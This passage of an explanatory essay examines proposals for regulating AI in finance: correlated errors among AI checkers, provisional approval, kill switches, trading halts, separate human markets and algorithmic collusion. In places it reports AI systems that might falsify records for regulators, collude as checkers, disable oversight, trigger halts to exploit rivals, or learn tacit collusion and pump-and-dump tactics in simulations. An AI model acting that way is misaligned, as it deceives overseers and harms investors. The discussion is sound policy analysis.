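|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each asked in two ways | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
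| *SynthAVE* | Combinations of models and instructions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people gave it, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The human annotators' errors also coincided, but less, and their effective number on the same task was 5.8 independent annotators.

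The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right in 93.3 per cent of cases, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel of eleven, although the mixed panel was far more independent. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions. Voting also doesn't always beat one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The *SynthAVE* panel, though, beat each of its members.

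The average correlation also doesn't show how often all the checkers fail at once. Suppose three checkers examine 100 fraudulent products. Each wrongly approves 10 of them, and any two checkers approve 4 of the same ones. The correlation is then 0.33 and the effective number of checkers is 1.8, whether or not all three approve the same frauds. If all three approve the same 4, those 4 get through whether the bank requires a majority or a unanimous vote to approve a product. If each pair shares a different 4, a majority vote lets 12 through and a unanimous vote lets none through.

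Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models studied failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3 per cent. No vote among the 67 could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems.

Brunnermeier proposes building panels of AI systems with different base models, training data and objectives. Rajan, who asked whether correlated behaviour was AI's greatest danger, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rewrite the opening of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. Their versions differed noticeably, and Gemini's was not in verse, but differences in style do not show whether the three would miss the same fraud. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested diversity on true and false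 claims, using signals from inside the models. With one method of reading those signals, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A bank could ask two models whether a fund can lose more than a tenth of its value in a month, and separately whether it cannot. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses cases in which both models answer both questions incorrectly.

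Brunnermeier also fears that the checkers might collude, since machines checking one another at machine speed are hard to observe. In Vaid's experiments, agents usually cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated, which suggests that a bank should at least keep its checkers from seeing one another's verdicts. Even then, somebody has to decide whether to trust the panel, so Brunnermeier thinks the panel could narrow the gap in understanding only under deliberate supervision.

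### Approval on the model of medicines

Regulators could also examine AI products before they are sold, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Brunnermeier sees the appeal, because suing an adviser afterwards achieves little if neither the buyer nor the regulator can tell what went wrong. But he thinks the comparison is weak. An AI adviser may change with every update or falsify the records that the regulator relies on, whereas a drug such as aspirin is stable and cannot fabricate evidence, so the result of a trial stays valid. A finite set of trials can also cover the limited ways a drug acts, but an agent can do more as its abilities grow.

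A firm could make an AI adviser more like a drug by keeping the version that the regulator tested and letting it choose only among ten index funds, without borrowing. Regulators also have experience with applicants who hide evidence, because drug companies have reasons to conceal bad results and the FDA inspects trial records. But an adviser's effects depend on how many people use it. Advising 1,000 clients to sell may hardly move prices, while advising 10 million to sell could cause a crash.

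Brunnermeier concludes that approval of an AI product should be provisional. Regulators would test it by trying to make it fail, watch it after release and withdraw it if necessary, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx.

Utah is trying a version of this with AI that prescribes medicine. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about her medical history and prescribes skin treatments. It handles only mild to moderate acne and refers other cases to a doctor. Doctors stay involved in the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and doctors review them afterwards until the 500th. After that, they review only a sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month.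 That price would hardly cover a doctor's review of every case.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with the company Nolla, lasts twelve months. It forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs and requires all parties to sign a written consent before the approved plan can change. These terms fit Brunnermeier's idea of provisional approval, although he puts more weight on continued monitoring, because an update can make an AI's earlier record worthless.

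If doctors checked 500 prescriptions and found no serious errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors was below 0.6 per cent, provided the cases were independent and the system stayed the same. A financial regulator could learn much less from 500 clients. If an adviser had them all sell insurance against a market crash, for example, all 500 would make money in a quiet year. But their results would be almost perfectly correlated, so by the formula for checkers they would count as about one test.

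Staged oversight has not satisfied most members of Utah's medical licensing board. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent are sampled after that. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day and authorised the Nolla pilot in October.

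### Keeping the supervisor ahead

Brunnermeier thinks a supervisor can evaluate an AI product only if she has a model at least as capable as the one that produced it. He therefore proposes banning the release of any AI model, or any financial product based on one, until the supervisor has a more capable model. He calls this rule "supervisory capability parity", but it requires the supervisor's model to be better, when his argument supports requiring only an equal one. If an equal model were enough, a developer could comply by giving the supervisor a copy of its new model before release. His rule would instead block the release of the world's most capable model until someone had built a better one.

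A government could try to build that model, but it would have to outdo every company in the industry. Otherwise the leading developer would have to hand over its next model early. This may sometimes be possible, since OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype alongside GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but the supervisor would then depend on a tool from a company she supervises. The rule would also mainly hold back the leader. Competitors could release weaker models at once, because the supervisor would already have a better one. One model can also be better than another at mathematics but worse at spotting fraud, so someone would have to decide what "more capable" means for each product.

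If a new model would prevent $10 million of card fraud a month, waiting six months for its successor would cost $60 million, and criminals could use other models in the meantime.

A US supervisor could not stop a foreign company from releasing a model abroad. If the company published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone could download and run it, and no regulator could recall the copies. The supervisor could download it too, but she would then only have the same model as everyone else, not the lead that Brunnermeier wants. She could forbid banks to use the model, but fraudsters could still use it.

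The United States has adopted something closer to parity. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes a licensing system in practice, partly because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month. Early access lets officials test a model before the public can use it, with a delay of weeks instead of a whole generation of models, but it does not give them a better model to check the new one.

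Even if a supervisor couldn't follow a more capable model's reasoning, the model would help her whenever it found a problem she could check herself. For example, it might search millions of possible market conditions and find a set in which a supposedly safe fund loses half its value. She could then recalculate the loss under those conditions without knowing how the model had found them, just as anyone can check that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them.

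If a supervisor's model found nothing wrong, she would have no result to check and would have to trust it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models, because they mark some correct answers as wrong. A supervisor whose model is better than the one it checks could therefore still be too lenient. Keeping some weaker models as well might help, since Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share few errors.

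## Prices, liquidity and the proposal for separate markets

An investor who can't check a company's accounts can still learn from its share price, because people who have studied the company trade on what they find. If they are optimistic, they buy, and the price rises. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices guide a whole economy in this way, even though each person knows only a fraction of what matters. Brunnermeier thinks AI trading could stop people from inferring what the buyers knew from the price.

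### From a price back to information

Suppose some traders have researched a company's profits, and their buying sets the share price in dollars at

price = 100 + β × signal

A signal of 1 means that profits will be 1 per cent higher than the public expects, and β is the number of dollars by which each unit of signal moves the price. If everyone knows that β is 2 and the price rises from $100 to $104, an observer who did no research can work out that the signal is 2 and so knows as much as the people who did the research. If the observer knows only that β is 1, 2 or 4, the signal could be 4, 2 or 1, so the observer can tell that the news is good but not how good.

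She needs to know more than that to decide whether to buy. If each extra 1 per cent of profit really adds $2 to a share's value, the shares that cost $104 are worth $108 if β is 1, $104 if β is 2 and $102 if β is 4, so they could be underpriced or overpriced.

Brunnermeier fears that β would depend on AI systems nobody can interpret. A market full of them would be even harder to interpret, because their strategies would differ and keep adapting. An economist could not treat them as one typical trader. Markets would become less efficient, he writes, "not because information is absent but because it can no longer be extracted". He concludes that the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information, would lose its foundation. He means especially its strong form, in which prices reflect even what only insiders know.

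The strong form has never described markets well. Insiders can profit from what they know, which is why the law restricts their trading. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices revealed everything, nobody would have a reason to pay for research. Prices also move when a pension fund sells shares to raise cash, so even an observer who knows β can't be sure that $104 reflects good news.

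A price can also be right even if investors can't infer the signal from it. If the shares are worth $104 and cost $104, an investor can safely buy them without knowing what the signal was. Competition pushes prices toward the shares' actual value, since a trader, who could be an AI system, can profit by noticing that β is 4 and selling the overpriced shares. A price that doesn't reveal the signal would do more harm to someone who uses it for another purpose, such as a manager using it to decide whether to build a factory, or a central bank looking for signs of inflation.

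People have never known one another's trading rules exactly, but they can learn about them from results. When the company reports profits 4 per cent above expectations, the observer learns that β was 1. If it stays at 1, she can read the next price correctly, even if she doesn't know how the traders' AI systems work. Brunnermeier's argument therefore holds only if β changes faster than people can learn it. That could happen if firms kept retraining their systems or the systems adapted to one another, but he gives no evidence of how fast β would change.

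### Misreading other traders before AI

Traders' uncertainty about one another can affect prices even without AI. In Banerjee and Green's model in *Signal or noise?* (2013), some traders don't know whether others are acting on information or on noise, meaning reasons unrelated to what a share is worth. Prices then react more to bad news than to good, and can even fall after good news. Papadimitriou (2023), in *Trading under uncertainty about other market participants*, finds that extreme news makes prices less informative when traders don't know how many of the others are informed.

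Rajan gave the real example of portfolio insurance in 1987. Funds that used it followed a rule to sell as the market fell, to limit their losses, and to buy as it rose. In the model in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992), other traders underestimate how many funds follow the rule, so they mistake the funds' buying for a sign of good news and prices rise too high. When the traders learn the truth, prices fall.

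Such a rule can cause a crash even if few funds follow it. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) built a model in which traders learn from prices, so a fall caused by the rule looks like bad news and discourages buyers. According to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, they found that insuring 5 per cent of the market could set off a 30 per cent fall if other traders were completely unaware of the insurers' plans. The article also quotes the economist Merton Miller, who thought announcing the sales in advance might have brought in buyers sooner.

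The 1987 crash supports Brunnermeier's view that misread trading can be dangerous, but it also shows that traders can misread trades that follow a simple rule. Portfolio insurance can be explained in a sentence. Miller's remedy could work for some AI trading, because a fund can announce that it will sell $1 billion of shares to pay pensions without explaining how its agent will time the orders. It would not work for an agent that decides minute by minute whether to sell at all.

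### Who would stop trading

Brunnermeier expects some people to withdraw from markets where others have better AI. A dealer's prices show why. She thinks a share is worth $100, but a fraction *q* of her customers know its true value, which is either $99 or $101. She sells at *s* dollars above $100 and buys at *s* dollars below it. She gains *s* from each ordinary customer and loses 1 − *s* to each informed one, so she breaks even when

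(1 − q)s = q(1 − s)

which simplifies to *s* = *q*. If one customer in ten is informed, she has to charge 10 cents a share. If AI raises that to three in ten, she has to charge 30 cents. Some ordinary customers then leave, the informed make up a larger share of those who remain, and she has to charge still more. The market can shut down completely, as in Akerlof's example of used cars.

Readable prices normally slow this process, because the public learns what the informed customers know by watching them trade. Brunnermeier argues that markets would break down sooner without that protection. He also mentions the Hirshleifer effect, which works in the other direction. Two neighbours can agree to share the cost of storm damage before either knows whose roof will be damaged, but not after they have learned this from a forecast. Less informative prices could preserve some of this insurance.

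Brunnermeier's claim about passive investing is weaker. He reasons that index funds become less attractive as prices become less informative, because they buy every share in a market without doing research and so rely on other people to get prices right. But most savers would otherwise have to pick shares themselves, in competition with AI traders. A saver who holds an index fund for thirty years rarely trades and so loses little to people who know more, which might give her more reason than before to choose one.

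At the Atlanta Fed's panel in May, Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, described a different way AI could make prices less informative. Trading firms can use AI to work out from market data what fund managers have learned through research. The managers then earn less from their research and may do less of it. In that case, prices would become less informative whether or not people could understand the AI's trades.

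### What AI has done to prices so far

Early evidence suggests that AI makes prices reflect some news faster. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that 21 per cent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and close to 60 per cent in 2024. They inferred this from whether ChatGPT's reading of companies' earnings calls helped explain the funds' trades, and a small survey of fund managers gave similar figures. Share prices usually react too little to earnings news at first and then drift in the same direction for weeks. After ChatGPT appeared, shares held more heavily by AI-reliant funds reacted more strongly in the first two days and drifted less over the next sixty trading days.

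The study also found that, as the dealer's example predicts, the gap between buying and selling prices in 2022 was wider for shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily. The effect was seven times as large on days with earnings news. By 2024, when most hedge funds used the technology, the extra gap on earnings days had disappeared. Dealers' higher charges may therefore be a problem mainly while a few traders have better tools than the rest.

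AI seems to have made share prices less informative about long-term earnings. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, studied US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023 and counted a fund as an AI fund once it hired a manager with AI expertise. AI funds' trades predicted earnings over the next year better than other funds' trades did, but were worse at predicting earnings more than two years ahead. The prices of shares they held also became better predictors of near-term earnings and worse predictors of later earnings, and the companies' investment responded less to their share prices. A manager planning a factory therefore loses useful information, but the likely cause is that AI funds pay less attention to the long term, not that nobody can interpret their trades. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, so newer systems may behave differently.

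Funds that let AI drive their strategy don't appear to trade alike. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that AI hedge funds' returns moved together less than those of other hedge funds. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) puts the average correlation between two AI funds at 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. But AI funds made up only about 2.7 per cent of the hedge funds studied in 2023. Many more funds use AI as a research tool, and a market dominated by AI traders could behave quite differently.

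Chen and colleagues also found that AI hedge funds' early advantage in returns had faded. A model by Meng and Chen (2026) offers one explanation. The profit available from a trading signal shrinks over time, and its half-life is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which the profit would shrink anyway and δ is the extra rate caused by AI investors trading on similar predictions. If θ is 0.1 a month and δ is zero, half the profit is gone after about seven months. If δ rises to 0.3, that takes less than two months. In their model, the amount of AI trading that is best for getting information into prices is greater than the amount that makes the market least fragile, so a regulator would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

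Panellists at the Atlanta Fed disagreed about how fragile AI would make markets. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described a simulation in which adaptive AI traders that could observe the whole market synchronised its movements and caused repeated crises when they made up only about 6 per cent of it. Foucault doubted that AI would necessarily make funds trade alike, since one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets and the same algorithm can produce different results from different data. The low correlation between AI funds supports his view for now, but funds that differ in ordinary months could still sell together in a crash.

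### Who buys when prices fall

A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. When many people want to sell at once, someone has to step in and buy. Brunnermeier argues that potential buyers will hesitate if they can't explain why the price has fallen.

Even a buyer who is right about a share's value can lose money. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed that traders with mistaken beliefs can deter better-informed ones, because nobody can predict how far the mistaken beliefs will push the price. For example, a fund manager pays $90 for a share worth $100. If the price falls to $80 before recovering, she has lost 11 per cent, and her clients may withdraw their money, forcing her to sell. Brunnermeier thinks AI trading would add to this risk, so people would buy less in a falling market and might sell, making the fall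 worse.

A buyer doesn't always need to know why a price has fallen. An investor who plans to hold a government bond until it matures knows what it will pay, so she can buy it cheaply whatever made others sell. Deciding whether to buy shares is harder, because the sellers may know something about the company that she doesn't.

Rajan asked whether AI might stay calm and supply liquidity when people panic. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 gives a partial answer. At 2.32 that afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, so if 20,000 changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. Fast trading firms bought contracts and quickly passed them on to one another, which increased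 trading volume and therefore the number the program tried to sell. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes as the price fell rapidly.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of every account in that market in *The Flash Crash*. The fastest traders went on trading in the same way as prices fell, but they never intended to hold many contracts for long. Together with slower dealers, they held a net total of no more than 6,000 contracts at any time, far too few to absorb the sale. Some longer-term investors bought about 50,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but others sold about 80,000.

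During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, many automated traders in the stock market held back when prices crossed safety limits in their systems. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some shares then traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. An AI trader built to keep trading through such swings would still need its owner's permission to run temporary losses.

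AI traders built on language models might stay calm in a crisis because they predict recovery too readily. Kedrosky's team gave language models disguised versions of seven financial crises from the past century and found that they tended to predict that everything would work out, while overreacting to trivial events. A trader with that bias would have done well by buying during the flash crash, when most prices recovered within the hour, but it would also have bought shares in Lehman Brothers in the summer of 2008, before the bank failed.

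### Trading halts

The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically halted trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. It began to recover soon after trading resumed. The selling program kept running for another six minutes while the price rose.

Brunnermeier thinks halts help by giving people time to restore a common understanding of what is happening. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash was hardly long enough for that. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders could enter new orders during the pause, which the exchange then matched with the waiting sell orders. A halt that gathers buyers this way could work even if people don't understand the market. But the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than before, and an official advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short after important news, according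 to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only the futures. Shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The next month, regulators approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Exchanges later replaced this rule with moving price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price.

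Halts can also cause the falls they are meant to stop. If trading will stop once the market is down 7 per cent, an investor who sees it down 6 per cent may sell immediately for fear of being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which didn't let a share move more than a set percentage in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a model to show that a halt rule can make the market more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

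Trading halts failed most clearly in China. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close that investors rushed to sell before the index reached the second. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule. US halts worked better in March 2020, when the market fell 7 per cent on four days and paused for 15 minutes each time. The next US threshold is 13 per cent, so investors had less reason to fear another halt soon after the first.

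According to Brunnermeier, AI traders could exploit any such rule. They could strengthen the magnet effect, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions that pay off when trading resumes. For example, if a share costs $90.20 and trading stops at $90, an agent might sell just enough to stop trading while a rival urgently needs to raise cash. It could then buy from the rival at a low price in the auction that reopens the market. People could do this too. Regulators could treat it as manipulation, but they would have to show that the agent's sales were meant to trigger the halt.

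Past experience with halts may also be a poor guide to markets full of AI. Foucault and two colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in an artificial market, then changed the smallest amount a price could move. Economic theory completely failed to predict their response. Regulators could first test new halt rules on AI traders in simulations, though the results might not hold after the traders are next updated.

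### Kill switches and human sign-off

A kill switch for a single firm is already an ordinary safeguard. European Union rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In the United States, a rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block orders that are obviously mistaken or exceed set limits. Such controls are meant to prevent failures like the one at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm that lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders into the market for about 45 minutes.

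Brunnermeier worries about a switch that would stop all AI trading at once. An agent might buy $100 million of shares, planning to sell futures to protect against a fall. If a regulator switched it off between the two trades and the market fell 5 per cent, its owner would lose $5 million. Such losses could lead to demands for more collateral and further sales. Automated traders also supply most of the market's liquidity, so turning them off would remove most of the buyers.

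Brunnermeier argues that regulators would be afraid to use the switch because society would depend on AI traders, so the traders wouldn't need to resist it. But he also cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight, which is a good reason to put the switch at the exchange, where an agent can't reach it.

Another safeguard is to require a person's approval for trades above a certain size. Brunnermeier sees a problem wherever the threshold is set. If it is too high, nobody checks the agent when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve trades out of habit. An employee who has to approve 600 trades in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. An agent could also avoid a $10 million threshold by splitting a large trade into orders of $9 million, unless the rule applied to their total.

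Warnings can do little to stop a trading error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Fixed limits in the bank's systems, which he couldn't override, blocked part of the order, and they stopped far more of it than his own judgement did. The systems also displayed 711 warnings, but he could dismiss them without reading them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the rest.

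Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, so she becomes liable for it without controlling it. This underestimates what she can check. She may not know why an agent wants to buy $50 million of a company's shares, but she can see that a 20 per cent fall would cost $10 million and refuse if the fund can't afford it. She would have much more trouble with a complicated contract whose possible losses she couldn't calculate.

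### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide trading between a venue for slow, simple orders and one for fast orders dominated by AI. If AI trading failed, people could keep trading on the slower venue. He compares this separation to a ship's watertight compartments. It would also make a kill switch more credible, because regulators could turn off the fast venue and let essential trading move to the slow one.

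Some historical evidence supports this. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price falls in five crashes with the falls they would expect from the amounts sold. Prices fell less than expected in 1929, which they attribute to slower selling and less closely connected markets. Brief crashes in 1987 and 2010 were worse than expected, probably because the selling was so fast.

But dividing a market leaves fewer buyers in each part. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Ananth Madhavan which found that trading in the funds with the most absurd prices during the flash crash was relatively fragmented across venues. Even on ordinary days, a seller on the slow venue might get a worse price because the best buyer is on the other one.

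Brunnermeier's proposal also combines two divisions, one between slow and fast trading and one between human and AI traders. An exchange can easily slow trading down, for instance by matching all orders once an hour. That would remove an AI trader's advantage in speed but not its advantage in understanding people. Keeping AI out would be much harder, because a person could type in whatever orders her AI system recommended. Prices on the two venues would influence each other as long as anyone could trade on both. A crash on the fast venue would reach the slow one unless regulators stopped trading between them in time.

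The slow venue's one real attraction is that the dealer in the earlier example could charge 10 cents instead of 30 if the venue kept out enough of the better-informed traders. American brokers already use this principle when they sell small investors' orders to trading firms, which are willing to pay because small investors seldom know more than they do. But those firms rely on computers. A human dealer would cost more, and a venue that used AI dealers would fail if the AI did.

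Traders also prefer to go where others are trading, and human venues have usually lost them to electronic ones. For more than a century, futures traders in Chicago shouted their orders on the exchange floor. When the exchange's owner, CME Group, closed most of its futures pits in 2015, they handled only 1 per cent of its futures trading. A venue that small could not take over the rest of the trading if the electronic market failed.

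Regulators would therefore probably have to require or pay for some of the trading. If pension funds traded $1 billion a day and had to send a tenth of it to the slow venue, at an extra cost of 0.05 per cent, they would pay an extra $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million over a 250-day trading year. That might be a reasonable price for insurance, but only if the slow venue could handle the surge of orders in a crisis. Exchanges could test this by closing the fast venue for an hour on a quiet day.

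## Collusion and manipulation by trading algorithms

A separate venue for people would not stop AI traders from cooperating at other investors' expense. Brunnermeier fears that they could do so without communicating, and in ways nobody could explain or detect. Economists call cooperation without an agreement tacit collusion. Two petrol stations on the same road do this if each keeps its price high because the other has always matched any cut. In simulations, simple trading algorithms have learned something similar. But the researchers could explain how the algorithms did it, so the simulations support only part of his fear.

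### What traders gain by holding back

Suppose two hedge funds know that a share is worth $12 more than everyone else thinks, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each buys 4,000, the price rises by $8, and each fund makes $4 a share, or $16,000. Neither could do better by changing its own order alone. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But each has a reason to cheat, because a fund that buys 4,000 while the other buys 3,000 makes $20,000 and leaves the other with $15,000.

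Holding back also makes the price less informative. It rises by only $6 of the $12 when the funds collude, compared with $8 when they compete.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms would learn to hold back in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated market had two informed traders, both Q-learning programs that used the same trial-and-error method as the ice-cream stall. It also had noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker saw the total of the informed and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and set one price for everybody.

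Each round began with a new asset. The programs were given its value, along with the previous asset's value and price. With 10 possible values and 31 price levels, there were 3,100 possible situations (10 × 10 × 31). Each program stored an estimate for each of 15 order sizes in every situation, or 46,500 estimates in all. In the stall's formula, α was 0.01 and γ was 0.95, so one result moved an estimate only slightly and later profits counted almost as much as immediate ones. The programs placed random orders less often as they learned. The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

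The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. When there was little noise trading, they still earned about 75 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, which put their profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. For the two hedge funds, that would mean buying 3,500 shares each and making $17,500 each. The price would rise by $7, leaving $5 of the news out of the price instead of $4. Nearly all the programs' profits came from the investors who ignored news.

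### Collusion through punishment

In quiet markets, the programs learned in stages to hold back. While both were still placing many random orders, large orders were the most profitable on average, so both programs began to favour them. But when both placed large orders, the price moved a long way and profits were low, so their estimates of the profit to be made after a large price move fell. Because a large order placed after a small price move led to that situation, its estimated profit also fell, eventually below that of a small order. From then on, both programs placed small orders as long as the price stayed close to the expected level, and large ones after it had moved too far.

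This works like a threat to punish cheating. The researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single round, and it made more money at the other's expense. In the next round, both placed large orders and earned less than usual. Large enough chance price moves had the same effect. The programs didn't react to a very small one, but they traded about equally aggressively after three larger ones of different sizes. When the researchers prevented the programs from using the previous price, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the punishment sustained the collusion.

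### Collusion through bad luck

The programs also made extra profits in very noisy markets, but for a different reason. If a program places a large buy order just as a pension fund happens to buy, the price jumps and the program loses money. After this unlucky loss, it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it gets few new results that could correct the estimate. After a lucky result, it would place the same order again, and later results would correct an estimate that was too high. Large orders lose the most on unlucky days, so the programs abandoned them too often.

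Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy. When they forced one program to place a larger order in the noisy market, it again gained at the other's expense, but the other did not retaliate. The researchers still count this as collusion because profits exceeded the competitive level and either program could have gained by deviating, though a court might see only two firms that traded too cautiously.

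The extra profits in noisy markets largely disappeared when both programs learned more carefully, giving each new result a tenth of the usual weight so that one bad day mattered less. A firm would also profit from using a better program when its rival used a crude one. However, when the researchers let the programs choose how carefully to learn, the programs could settle on crude learning together.

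### Bubbles for people who chase prices

In a pump-and-dump scheme, traders push a price up and then sell to people who buy because it has risen. For example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. Informed traders buy together and keep buying past $104, trend followers join in, and the price reaches $110. The informed traders sell on the way up and near the top. The price then falls back to $104, and anyone who bought at the top has lost $6 a share.

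Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why such a scheme is hard to sustain without an agreement. Once the bubble is large, every member wants to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the members can do little to punish whoever spoiled it. In simulations, though, learning algorithms overcame both problems without communicating. The algorithms had a planning module that accounted for how a trade now would change later opportunities for profit. They created bubbles when trend followers were a strong force in the market and the traders who might have bet against the bubble had limited means. They could also push a price too low and profit from the recovery.

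Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that ordinary Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern, so planning made an important difference. In his example, the bubble begins with a real increase in the asset's value, which would make it harder for an investigator to tell manipulation from enthusiasm.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, compared Q-learning programs with language models in a game about an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to withdraw their money or stay. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. Anyone who stays gets

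2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how good the fund's prospects are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the number who withdraw. Withdrawals hurt those who stay because the fund has to sell assets at a discount. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody withdraws, 1.00 when 20 do and 0.79 when 29 do. Below 0.5 it is always better to withdraw, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay. In between, an investor should do whatever she expects most of the others to do.

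The Q-learning programs played 500,000 rounds. The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, and each made a single decision without practice.

| Version of the game | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All withdraw below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may fail and pay nothing | Withdraw even where staying is clearly better | Almost unchanged |
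| Each investor has only a rough private estimate of θ | Withdraw too often if the estimates are poor | Close to the theoretical prediction |

The copies of DeepSeek disagreed in the first version despite having identical instructions. In their written reasoning, some assumed the others would stay, some treated either choice as equally likely, and some prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which mattered because the instructions gave no reason to prefer one assumption over another.

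In the second version, the fund paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before deducting the cost of withdrawals. With θ at 0.8, staying paid 1.6 on average if nobody withdrew, while withdrawing paid a certain 1. But each failure lowered a Q-learning program's estimate of the payoff from staying, and a program that stopped staying could not correct the estimate. The same bias raised the trading programs' profits by making them too cautious in noisy markets, but it cost the fund's investors money. When investors recovered 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, the θ at which the programs switched to staying fell by about 0.2.

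### Whether the simulations support the warning

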